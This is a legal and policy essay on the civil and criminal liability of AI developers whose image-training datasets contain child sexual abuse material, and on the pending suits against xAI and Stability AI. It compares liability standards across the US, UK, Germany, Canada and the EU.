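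The law could also require developers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such a rule may exclude people with little money whose activities are worthwhile. Many academic dataset builders would probably be among them.

### When courts get it wrong

Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out the best level of care and find out what the defendant actually did. Suppose courts in the example mistakenly accept hash matching as enough. The developer then spends 1 million on hash matching and does nothing more, which leaves victims with 4 million of harm. If courts instead demand exhaustive review, the developer won't comply, because complying would cost 9 million, while choosing the third option and paying damages costs 4 million. The excessive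 standard then has the same effect as strict liability. Victims are therefore worse off when courts mistakenly set the standard too low than when they set it too high.

Developers often don't know in advance what a court will require. Shavell's survey explains that they will then tend to take too much care, because spending a little more greatly reduces the risk of losing a case. For training data, this could mean discarding far more lawful material than necessary, such as every picture of a child.

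Courts can also misjudge the harm, because it is hard to put a price on what a survivor suffers when a developer copies images of her abuse yet again. Strict liability is more vulnerable to this error. If courts award 60% of the true harm, hash matching alone costs the developer 3.4 million under either standard. Under strict liability, the third option now costs 3.6 million, so the developer chooses hash matching alone. Under negligence, the third option still costs 3 million, so the developer chooses it.

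Splitting the damages has a similar effect. If a strict rule made the dataset publisher and the developer each pay half, the developer would again stop at hash matching. Under negligence, if only the developer was careless, it would pay all the damages. But exempting one of them wouldn't solve the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's theory to the AI supply chain and warns that any party without exposure to liability will invest too little in preventing harm it could have reduced.

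It is also unclear which standard costs less to run, and Shavell leaves the question open. Strict liability encourages more claims, but each negligence claim costs more because the parties must argue about whether the defendant took enough care.

### The debate about AI developers

Most recent scholarship concerns harm from AI in general, and much of the disagreement is about how hard negligence is to prove. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, likens developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. US law applies strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, Weil lists the need to prove negligence as one of two main failings of current law.

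*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that arguments about the two standards have changed little since Roman times, and considers strict liability viable where nobody can identify who was at fault. This reason is weaker for screening than for a model's behaviour. A claimant who can get the developer's log can check whether the developer compared its files with a hash list, whereas no one can find a careless decision by reading billions of weights. More generally, Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, concludes from an economic analysis that AI fits traditional liability rules better than many scholars assume.

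Weil's comparison also has trouble meeting the condition that the activity be uncommon. Keeping a tiger is unusual, but gathering training data from the web is routine in the AI industry. Shavell (2018) rejects that condition, arguing that it rests on a logical error and that strict liability would be desirable for some common activities too. If he is right, it is no defence that every developer scrapes the web. The case for strict liability would then depend on how much risk remains after careful screening.

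Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects to strict liability for all AI harms. He points out that an AI treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot, and that no theory of tort law justifies a separate system for AI alone. These are good objections to a general rule, but they are weaker against a narrow rule for unscreened web-scale datasets, especially if the rule also covered people who collected such data for purposes other than AI.

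In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi, a scholar of law and computer science, favours strict liability for now because AI is still an "interloper" in society. Choi argues that courts should later move to ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on basic standards, and to a professional standard, like that for doctors, where they don't. Experts may already be close to agreeing on hash matching as a basic standard. A professional standard would be riskier for victims because it usually depends on what competent practitioners do. If most developers only matched hashes, doing the same would be a defence, however much harmful material got through. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi stresses that negligence has the merit of directing attention to the people who build a system and how they work.

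Ramakrishnan would address the problem of proof by changing the negligence standard instead of abandoning it. When a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a serious crime, he would let the claimant take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This could help a survivor whose face appears in a new abuse image, but it would not help someone whose photograph is in the training data and has never visibly affected an output.

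Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how much liability can achieve alone. With two co-authors, Ramakrishnan argued in Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the core problem. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines his proposals, which add compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. These measures suit disasters that would bankrupt a developer, but most victims of illegal training data never learn what happened. Ramakrishnan's case for regulation is stronger here, because an inspector with access to the dataset can act without the claimant that even punitive damages require.

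## When is it a crime to train on child abuse images?

The main CSAM offences in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada cover possessing, copying or distributing illegal images. None mentions training a model. But a developer has to possess images to train on them, so a developer whose dataset contains abuse images has usually done the forbidden act already. Whether it has also committed a crime depends on its state of mind.

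Countries differ on how much a person who handles a child abuse image must have known to be guilty of a crime, and on who has to prove it. Three people might handle the same image before and during AI training. One publishes a list of web addresses that includes a link to the image. Another uses a program to download everything on the list and never looks at the files. A third hears that the files include abuse images and trains a model on them anyway.

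### Knowledge in the United States

In the 1950s a Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for booksellers to keep an obscene book in their shops, even if they didn't know what was in it. The Supreme Court struck down this strict liability in *Smith v. California* (1959), although obscene books have no constitutional protection. Justice Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who could be jailed for a book he hadn't read would stock only the few he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books too. He accepted that a state may punish a grocer for selling bad food, however careful the grocer was, because an overcautious grocer doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

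Brennan's reasoning applies fairly well to a dataset publisher, who can't inspect every one of six billion images. But a court might not see collecting pictures for a machine as the same kind of speech as selling books. Brennan also left open whether a state could require a bookseller to investigate suspicious stock, or to explain why he hadn't. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court accepted recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, as enough for a state offence of possessing child pornography. So American legislators could probably set a lower standard than knowledge, as long as they didn't impose strict liability.

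Congress limited the crime to people who act "knowingly", a word that comes before the forbidden acts in GovInfo's *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*, the official text of section 2252A. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court decided what a defendant must know under a closely related section. The owner of a video company had sold tapes of the actress Traci Lords, made before she turned 18, to undercover police. The most natural grammatical reading of that section required only that he know he was shipping a tape. The Court rejected that reading because it would make criminals of a shopkeeper who returns a customer's developed film without looking at it and a new tenant who stores the last tenant's unopened post. It held that the defendant must know both that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a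 minor.

Federal judges still instruct juries that the defendant must have knowingly received the images and known that they showed a minor. The US District Court for the Northern District of Iowa did so in a case about images received in 2022 and 2023. US courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so a defendant who believed that an image very probably showed a minor and deliberately avoided confirming it counts as having known.

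Federal law also has a narrow defence for people who find that they possess such images. According to Justia's *2001 US Code* (2001), the defendant must have had fewer than three images and acted promptly and in good faith. According to PolicyRisk, the defendant must either destroy the images or report them to the police and hand them over. The defence does not cover distribution, and it is almost useless for a web-scale dataset because such a dataset may contain thousands of illegal images.

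A similar defence in the related section is based on the number of "matters" instead of images. The Ninth Circuit's *Sexual Exploitation of Child* defines a matter as a physical medium, such as a hard drive. A thousand pictures on one drive might therefore count as a single matter, but a prosecutor could avoid this argument by charging the developer under section 2252A.

### The burden of proof in the United Kingdom

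English law has two main offences. The Protection of Children Act 1978 forbids making, distributing or showing indecent photographs of children, and section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 forbids possessing them. In a possession case, the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the defendants knew what the photographs showed. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they had a legitimate reason, or that they had not seen the photograph and neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was indecent. They also have a defence if they were sent the photograph without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The first two defences also apply to distribution.

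The phrase "cause to suspect" makes this offence quite different from the American one. The test is what the facts would have led a sensible person to suspect, so a careless developer can be guilty. In effect, this is a due diligence standard with the burden of proof on the defendant, much like the Canadian rule in *Sault Ste. Marie*, except that a conviction for possession can lead to five years in prison.

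English courts have held that downloading a picture counts as making one. The offence of making an image is stricter in that the defence of having no cause to suspect doesn't apply. But it is milder in that the making must be deliberate, by someone who knows that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent picture of a child, as the Court of Appeal ruled in *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002). Any single download is unlikely to be illegal when perhaps one picture in a million is.

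### Intent in Germany and knowledge in Canada

Section 184b of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to distribute, obtain or possess CSAM. Carelessness is not enough for a conviction, but Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that conditional intent is. In German law, this means that a person considers the result possible and accepts it. Someone who sees the same risk but seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. A court cannot observe acceptance directly, so it has to infer it from what the person did.

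A developer's care can still matter as evidence of intent. For the study, two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed cases in which a user generates abuse images with someone else's model. They concluded that a provider with state-of-the-art safeguards is unlikely to be guilty of aiding the user, but that weak or missing safeguards may suggest the provider accepted the risk. The first safeguard they recommend is keeping illegal content out of the training data. They also warn that terms of use forbidding abuse images may count against a provider, because they show that it foresaw the danger. Technical expertise can count against a developer too, since an expert can't easily claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse the model. These expert opinions don't bind courts, but they suggest that a German developer would be unwise to rely on the rule that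 negligence is not a crime.

Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code forbids making, distributing, possessing and accessing such material. The *Sault Ste. Marie* rule doesn't extend to serious crimes like these, for which Canada's Supreme Court requires a guilty mind. In *R. v. Morelli* (2010), the court explained that people possess an image on a computer only if they knowingly acquire and control the underlying file. Wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge. Canada also has a defence for acts that have a legitimate purpose connected with justice, science, medicine, education or art and pose no undue risk of harm to children. A laboratory building a detector of abuse images could plausibly use this defence, but a company training a commercial image generator would find it harder to justify needing the images.

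### The publisher, the downloader and the trainer

The publisher has the best defence in the United States, where a web address is not a visual depiction. A prosecutor there would probably have to show that the publisher knew where the link led and meant to help people reach the photograph. Canada, Germany and Britain also punish offering images or making them available, which could include giving out a link. Canadian prosecutors would still have to prove knowledge and German ones at least conditional intent, while a British publisher would have to show that it had no cause to suspect. A new British offence of running or moderating internet services used for child sexual exploitation requires intention, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, so it wouldn't apply to careless publishers.

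A publisher like LAION, which downloaded the pictures to score them, would also need a defence for downloading them. LAION is German, so the issue would be conditional intent. Its leaders' early suspicions would help a prosecutor, but its filter would help the defence, because people who try to keep illegal images out have not clearly accepted that some will get in.

The downloader is harder to defend than the tenant with the unopened post because, since Thiel's report, anyone who gathers billions of web images can be practically certain that some are illegal, without knowing which. Section 2252A makes it a crime to knowingly possess a disk that contains an illegal image, and a prosecutor could argue that the downloader knows the disk contains one. The best reply is that the Supreme Court thought it absurd to convict a shopkeeper for returning a roll of developed film without looking at it,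 even though a shop that handles thousands of rolls can be fairly sure that a few show abuse. An American or Canadian court would therefore probably require more than statistics to prove knowledge. A downloader who refused free hash matching to avoid finding out would be at much greater risk of conviction.

In Britain the same statistics may be enough to cause suspicion, although a court would have to decide whether suspicion about a collection extends to each photograph in it. Someone who downloaded an old copy of LAION-5B after December 2023 would struggle to argue that they had no reason to be suspicious. Someone who downloaded a new collection and checked it against several hash lists would have a stronger defence, because a file that passes gives less reason to suspect it. Screening would also help a German downloader, as evidence that they had not accepted the risk of obtaining illegal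 images.

The trainer's liability depends largely on how precise the warning was. If it identified the files, the trainer has the knowledge that each of the four countries requires, and keeping the files is a crime unless one of the narrow defences applies. If the trainer was told only that the dataset contained abuse images somewhere, they still know more than general statistics could show. Continuing to train without checking would then look like wilful blindness in North America and acceptance in Germany, and in Britain the warning itself is cause to suspect.

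The trainer may be a company, in which different people know different things. German criminal law applies only to individuals, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues expect the person legally responsible for the company to be held liable, not the developers it employs. In Britain, Forbes Solicitors' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the state can now prosecute a company for any crime that a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority. It therefore matters whether a warning reaches senior managers, because if a junior engineer reads it and tells nobody, it may be impossible to prove that any senior manager knew.

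### Whether the weights are illegal images

If a model's weights count as CSAM, a trainer who deletes the photographs after training and keeps only the weights still possesses illegal material, and so does everyone who downloads the model.

If a model has memorised an illegal photograph closely enough for a prompt to reproduce it, the model's weights arguably meet the legal definition of an image. In US law, a "visual depiction" includes stored data that a computer can convert into a picture, and English law defines photographs in much the same way. An ordinary image file is also just numbers until a program decodes it. Every copy of such a model would spread the victim's picture further, which is the harm that the ban on distribution is meant to prevent.

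However, an image file decodes into one particular picture, whereas an image model turns random noise and a prompt into any number of different ones. If the ability to produce an abuse image were enough, even a model trained only on lawful pictures could be illegal, since models can combine things they have seen separately. Nearly every capable image generator would then be contraband. American courts resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, which supports Gupta's view that weights are probably not a visual depiction. Under the Ninth Circuit's definition, the hard drive that holds the weights is "matter", but the prosecution would still have to show that the drive contained a depiction.

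The more convincing position, between these two, is that weights are illegal only if they contain a memorised abuse image that someone can extract. This fits the wording of the definitions without banning every image generator. But it is very hard to apply, because the obvious test is to prompt the model for the image, which American researchers can't legally do. Most people who hold such a model would also not know what it had memorised, so under a knowledge standard they would be innocent even if the weights were illegal, at least until someone told them.

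In *No Loopholes*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) called on the EU to prohibit training any type of AI model on existing abuse imagery, and to prohibit possession of such models. Prosecutors would then only have to show what a model was trained on, so they could avoid arguments about memorisation. But unless the law required knowledge, it would make criminals of people who had downloaded an early version of Stable Diffusion and never heard of LAION.

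### New offences for AI tools

Recent British and European legislation focuses instead on what a tool is for. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", which is a "thing" made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. The maximum sentence is five years. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can apply to both downloadable weights and closed models.

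The words "for use" limit the offence. Someone who trains Stable Diffusion further on lawful photographs so that it will produce abuse images has adapted it for that use. A developer that trained a general image model on LAION-5B, without knowing that the dataset contained abuse images, has not adapted the model for that use, at least on the most natural reading. The offence therefore does little about illegal training data itself. The difficult cases will involve people who adapt models for adult pornography, knowing that many users will want pictures of children.

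The Act sets different standards for different people. Those who possess or supply an image generator have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, as with photographs. Those who make or adapt one can't use that defence, though anyone who makes a tool for a purpose almost certainly knows that purpose. A website that stores models for its users commits no offence if it didn't know what a file was and removed it promptly after finding out. This knowledge standard would apply to a typical model hub. Directors and managers are personally liable if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

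Section 72 was not yet in force in late August 2026. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, and *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWF, notes that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. A second DWF summary lists "image generators" among the changes already in force, but under the heading of intimate image abuse, for which the Act has a separate offence. On 25 August, the official legislation website's copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as "prospective".

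The EU is further behind. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in June 2026 to replace the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, according to the Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The Star's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) reported that people who design or adapt AI systems to produce abuse material, or who acquire, possess or spread such systems, will face up to two years in prison. *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, stresses that the directive "targets intent and design" and doesn't criminalise general-purpose or open AI. The IWF (2026) welcomed the new offences, although rules on design and adaptation are narrower than the ban on training it had wanted. A parliamentary committee was due to endorse the deal on 4 November, according to the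 EPP Group's *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire*. Member states will then have three years to change their criminal codes, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

### What the Anderegg ruling protects

Web-scale datasets now also include abuse images generated by other models. In the United States, these can have a different legal status from photographs of real children. Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, used a modified version of Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic images of children in sexual acts. ISBA's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026) lists charges of producing, distributing and possessing such images and sending them to a child under 16.

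On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) explains that the judges considered themselves bound by two Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on virtual child pornography because making it neither records a crime nor creates a victim. One judge agreed with the result but wrote that courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026).

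The protection covers only images "not depicting a particular child", according to PACT's *Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected Under Supreme Court Precedent*. It excludes photographs of real victims because the Supreme Court allows those to be banned for the harm to the child, not for obscenity. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the Court described such pictures as a lasting record of the abuse, which hurts the child again as it circulates. *Osborne*, the decision that accepted recklessness, also refused to extend *Stanley* to people who keep child pornography at home. The Seventh Circuit did not protect everything Anderegg was accused of, and The Daily Wire's *You Can't Be Charged For Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules* reported that the other three charges were still pending.

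Almost none of this helps a commercial developer, whose servers are not in a home and whose scraped data will probably include photographs of real children. A hobbyist who trains a model at home only on generated images might be able to rely on the ruling, but only against a charge of possessing them. Prosecutors could reply that generated images have real victims if the model that made them was trained on photographs of abuse. That would bring the case closer to *Ferber*, but prosecutors would have to prove the connection, which is as hard for them as for a victim who sues.

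European legislators considered a similar exception and met strong opposition, including from the internet industry. In 2024 the member states proposed a text that would in effect have decriminalised making and possessing AI-generated abuse images for personal use, according to the *Position paper on Artificial Intelligence generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) by ECLAG, a coalition of child protection groups, and DOT Europe, which represents internet companies. The Parliament Magazine's article states that such material will be illegal throughout the EU under the 2026 deal.

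## Can victims sue the developer under product liability law?

A survivor can sue a developer for damages without a prosecutor. Product liability law could help her because it is what American lawyers call strict, meaning that a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes, however careful it was. But she must first prove that the model is defective. For the kind of defect she is most likely to allege, she usually has to prove that the developer could reasonably have built the model differently, which is close to proving negligence.

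### Three kinds of defect

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola in a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. She couldn't say what the bottling company had done wrong, but in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the state's Supreme Court let her win by inferring negligence from the explosion. Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that the company should pay even if it had not been negligent, because it was better placed than a waitress to prevent such accidents and insure against them. The court adopted his view in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, and most other states followed.

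Courts now distinguish three kinds of defect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines them; the institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. The manufacturer is liable for it "even though all possible care was exercised", so this liability is strict. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every unit has it. A warning defect is the lack of reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

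A court can identify a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, by comparing the product with a sound one. If the design is at fault, every unit has the same flaw, so there is no sound one to compare. The injury alone proves little, since even a well-designed knife cuts people. Under the Restatement, the court therefore compares the product with one that the manufacturer could have made instead. The claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Whether an alternative is reasonable depends on its cost, the harm it would prevent and how much less useful it would make the product, which are much the same factors that Judge Hand weighed in the barge case.

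In the earlier example of four screening options, a developer that used hash matching, classifiers and human review would have no reasonable alternative, because exhaustive review would cost far more than the extra harm it prevented. Its design would not be defective, so victims would bear the remaining harm, as they would under negligence.

California law, which governs productliability claims in the state where the main suits against xAI are pending, is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. This resembles a due diligence standard with the burden of proof on the defendant. She can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited that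 test to cases that people can judge from everyday experience. Few people know from experience how to screen five billion images, but a survivor could reply that everyone expects an image generator not to have been trained on images of child abuse.

### Which kind of defect an illegal image would be

If a developer meant to keep illegal images out of its training data and one got through, the image resembles a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, because the product departed from its intended design. A court that accepted this would hold the developer liable however good its filters were. At least one claimant has pleaded a manufacturing defect. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that a woman sued xAI in January 2026, pleading both design and manufacturing defects, after its chatbot Grok altered a clothed photograph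 of her to show her in a bikini. She alleges that xAI, unlike its competitors, doesn't filter sexual and abusive content out of its training data. That allegation fits a design defect better, because a company that never planned to filter its data has not departed from its intended design.

Whether an abuse image in the training data counts as a manufacturing defect depends largely on how a court describes the intended design. If the plan was "a dataset without abuse images", every such image departs from it, but if the plan was "collect these links and delete whatever matches this list", an unlisted image can get through even when the process works as intended. Comparing copies of the model doesn't help to settle this, because they are all identical. A public promise of clean data would give the claimant a specification to cite, so the manufacturing rule could penalise a more careful developer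 over one that promised nothing. Courts will more likely treat screening as a design question, because a filtering decision affects every copy of the model.

A warning cannot protect the child in the photograph, who never uses the model. A dataset publisher's warning could help if it told developers to run hash matching before keeping any files, but a dataset may not count as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability claim because the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be. A list of links and captions is more like the encyclopedia, while an image generator is more like software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim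 over a chatbot app to proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the app expressed.

Claimants also face a problem because courts developed product liability mainly for physical injuries and damaged property, and are wary of claims for emotional distress alone. But when someone copies or alters a survivor's picture, she usually suffers distress, fear and damage to her reputation.

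### The suits against xAI and Stability AI

In March 2026, three plaintiffs from Tennessee, two of them still minors, sued xAI in federal court in San Jose. According to their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a man used an app built on Grok to turn ordinary photographs of them, including yearbook and homecoming pictures, into sexual images. Lieff Cabraser, one of their law firms, says that he traded the images online for abuse images of other children and that police have since arrested him.

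In this first version of the suit, the plaintiffs stated that the photographs became unlawful only when Grok altered them. The suit was not about illegal training data, but training data was part of the alternative design they proposed. They argued that the industry standard is to filter sexual and abusive content out of training sets, because nobody can stop a model that makes sexual images of adults from making them of children. They listed filters on prompts and finished images as further precautions. They also alleged that xAI used none of the standard methods, although their complaint mentions an instruction telling Grok not to create abuse material.

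The complaint contains one count of strict liability for design and one of negligent design, and they are hard to tell apart. The plaintiffs allege in the first that "alternative designs were available" that would have reduced the output of abuse images, and in the second that a reasonable company would have designed a safer product. Mostly the same evidence would prove both.

On 14 July 2026, the plaintiffs amended the suit to add two more women as plaintiffs and Stability AI as a defendant. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports the allegation that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 as an open-weight model even though it knew the model had trained on CSAM. It is well established that LAION-5B contained such images and that Stable Diffusion used LAION's links, but Stability AI's knowledge is only alleged. The first Stable Diffusion model came out in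 August 2022, sixteen months before Thiel published his report. The plaintiffs would therefore need to show that some earlier warning reached the company, such as the remarks people were already making about LAION's captions and pictures. After December 2023 the company almost certainly knew about the problem, but other people had downloaded the model long before then.

The plaintiffs have better evidence of an alternative design, because Stability AI built one itself. According to Huo, the company said it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and users complained of censorship. Researchers found that this version was much less popular than those before and after it, and that a more recent version produced a higher share of sexual content. The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI removed the restrictions to win users back. Stability AI answered that it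 has robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

A court would have to decide how much this loss of popularity counts against the safer design. It should consider whether the filter also made the model worse at drawing clothed people or ordinary scenes, but it should disregard the loss of users who left because they could no longer make sexual images of people they knew.

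Neither version of the suit is a good test of liability for illegal training images. Lieff Cabraser describes the two proposed nationwide classes as people whose real childhood images were used to produce sexual content, through Grok or apps built on Stability AI's models. A survivor whose photograph was in LAION-5B belongs to neither class unless someone has also used their childhood images to produce sexual content in one of these ways.

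A third case, filed in the same court on 26 August 2026, comes closer. A woman whose abuse images have circulated online since at least the early 2000s sued xAI. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reports that she accuses the company of training Grok on those images and then on new ones that Grok had made. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train* gives some of the grounds for the claim: her images have well-known hashes, investigators and others have found them on xAI's services, and xAI's terms treat anything posted on X as training material. She also alleges that Grok has generated images of her.

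This makes it plausible that xAI trained on her pictures, but doesn't prove it. A company can reserve the right to train on every post and still run hash matching first, and her pictures are the kind that hash matching catches. The generated images don't prove it either, because a user may have uploaded an old photograph of her and asked Grok to alter it, as in the March case. A match between a generated picture and one of her listed hashes would be much stronger evidence. A newly made picture normally has its own hash, so a match would suggest that someone had posted the old photograph or that Grok had reproduced it almost exactly.

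No court has ruled on any of these allegations at trial, and the rulings reported so far are procedural. A judge allowed the women bringing a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes to remain anonymous, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September 2026, a judge also refused to pause a deepfake suit or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

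xAI's view is that the users are to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, describes its suit against a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to generate abuse material. In US law, a user's crime doesn't necessarily free the manufacturer if the crime was foreseeable, and both companies will probably also invoke Section 230, the American safe harbour for online platforms.

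### Masha's Law

The survivor in the August case and the plaintiffs in the March case all rely on Masha's Law, section 2255 of the federal criminal code. It is named after Masha Allen, whose adoptive father abused her and put the pictures online. Anyone who was a victim of certain federal sex offences as a child and suffered personal injury as a result can sue for either actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. The court can add punitive damages. Since 2022 there has been no time limit for claims that had not already expired, and the defendant need not have a criminal conviction.

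The fixed sum removes one of the main difficulties of a civil claim, putting a monetary value on the harm. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), an expert witness had altered innocent stock photographs of two girls into sexual images to use as courtroom exhibits. The Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl without proof of the amount of her losses, and it accepted damage to reputation and emotional well-being as personal injury. The case is a useful precedent for victims of AI-altered images, and it avoids the problem that emotional harm poses in product liability claims.

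The March complaint refers to $150,000 "per victim" in one paragraph and "per violation" in others. The statute uses neither phrase. In *Prewett v. Weems* (2014), the Sixth Circuit decided, under an earlier wording, that a victim receives the minimum once, not once per violation. Even with one award per victim, a class of a thousand could claim $150 million, and the plaintiffs expect several thousand members.

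A claim under Masha's Law requires a violation of one of the listed criminal statutes. The March plaintiffs rely on three offences in section 2252A: producing an altered image of an identifiable child with intent to distribute it, distributing child pornography, and possessing it. Each requires the defendant to act "knowingly". The plaintiffs must therefore prove knowledge, even though the fixed damages make the claim look like strict liability.

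The plaintiffs try to prove knowledge from how xAI designed and sold Grok. They point to its "Spicy Mode", to an instruction that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean someone under 18, and to public reports of sexualised images of children. These facts could show that xAI knew Grok was producing such images, but a court might still require knowledge of particular images, which no employee may have seen before Grok sent them to a user.

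Stability AI is harder to sue on this basis. If the Tennessee man's app ran a downloaded copy of its model, Stability AI never held the images he made. It did hold training images, but the Tennessee plaintiffs' pictures were ordinary photographs taken years after the early models came out, so other victims would have to bring any claim about illegal training images. In the August case, the survivor's own abuse images are allegedly in the dataset, and the offence of possession fits her case well if she can prove that xAI knew they were there.

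### The EU directive and the American bill

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and its recitals mention AI systems. Earlier products, such as the first Stable Diffusion models, remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

Information is not a product under the new directive, so a published list of links probably isn't one either. A claimant could argue that the dataset is a component of the finished model, since components can be intangible. But the dataset shaped the weights and is no longer there, so it is doubtful that it counts as "integrated" into them. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who gives away a model would normally be exempt, while a company that builds the model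 into a paid app is liable for the whole product.

European law has one test instead of three kinds of defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove that the developer was careless or describe an alternative design, although the developer will surely argue that people are not entitled to expect a level of safety that is impossible to achieve. The court must consider reasonably foreseeable use. It cannot reduce the manufacturer's liability to the claimant merely because a third party, such as the user of a "nudify" app, also contributed to the harm.

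A developer can escape liability by proving that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control, nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence is hopeless for images already on hash lists, but a developer might try it for unlisted ones. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 1995, under the earlier directive, after a mineral water bottle with a hairline crack exploded and injured a child. The bottler argued that no inspection could reliably find such cracks. The court held that the defence covers unknown kinds of danger, not a known danger that the manufacturer cannot spot in a particular bottle. Illegal images in web-scale datasets have been a known danger since Thiel's report. If courts follow this reasoning, the European rule is considerably stricter than the American rule for design defects.

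However, the directive covers a narrower range of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, damaged property and lost or corrupted private data. According to its recitals, an invasion of privacy alone doesn't create liability. A survivor could claim if seeing a generated image of herself led to a diagnosed anxiety disorder, but not for humiliation or anger alone.

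In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to cover more of these cases. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but under certain conditions courts would have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone whose harm falls outside the product directive must therefore rely on data protection law or national negligence law.

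US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products, ending the argument over whether software is a product, and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, missing warnings and some other failings. It also counts emotional distress as harm, which would help victims of altered images more than the European directive does. But design claims would still depend largely on reasonable care and reasonable alternatives, so the bill would not make developers strictly liable for every illegal image their filters miss.

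### One image among billions

If a survivor learns that her photograph was in a dataset and sues a developer that trained on it, what else she must prove depends on the harm she alleges.

If the harm is the copying itself, product liability hardly fits, because it covers harm caused by a defective product and the survivor's complaint is about how the developer made the model. Masha's Law fits better because the wrong is possession, but the survivor still has to show that this developer's possession injured her when thousands of other people hold the same picture.

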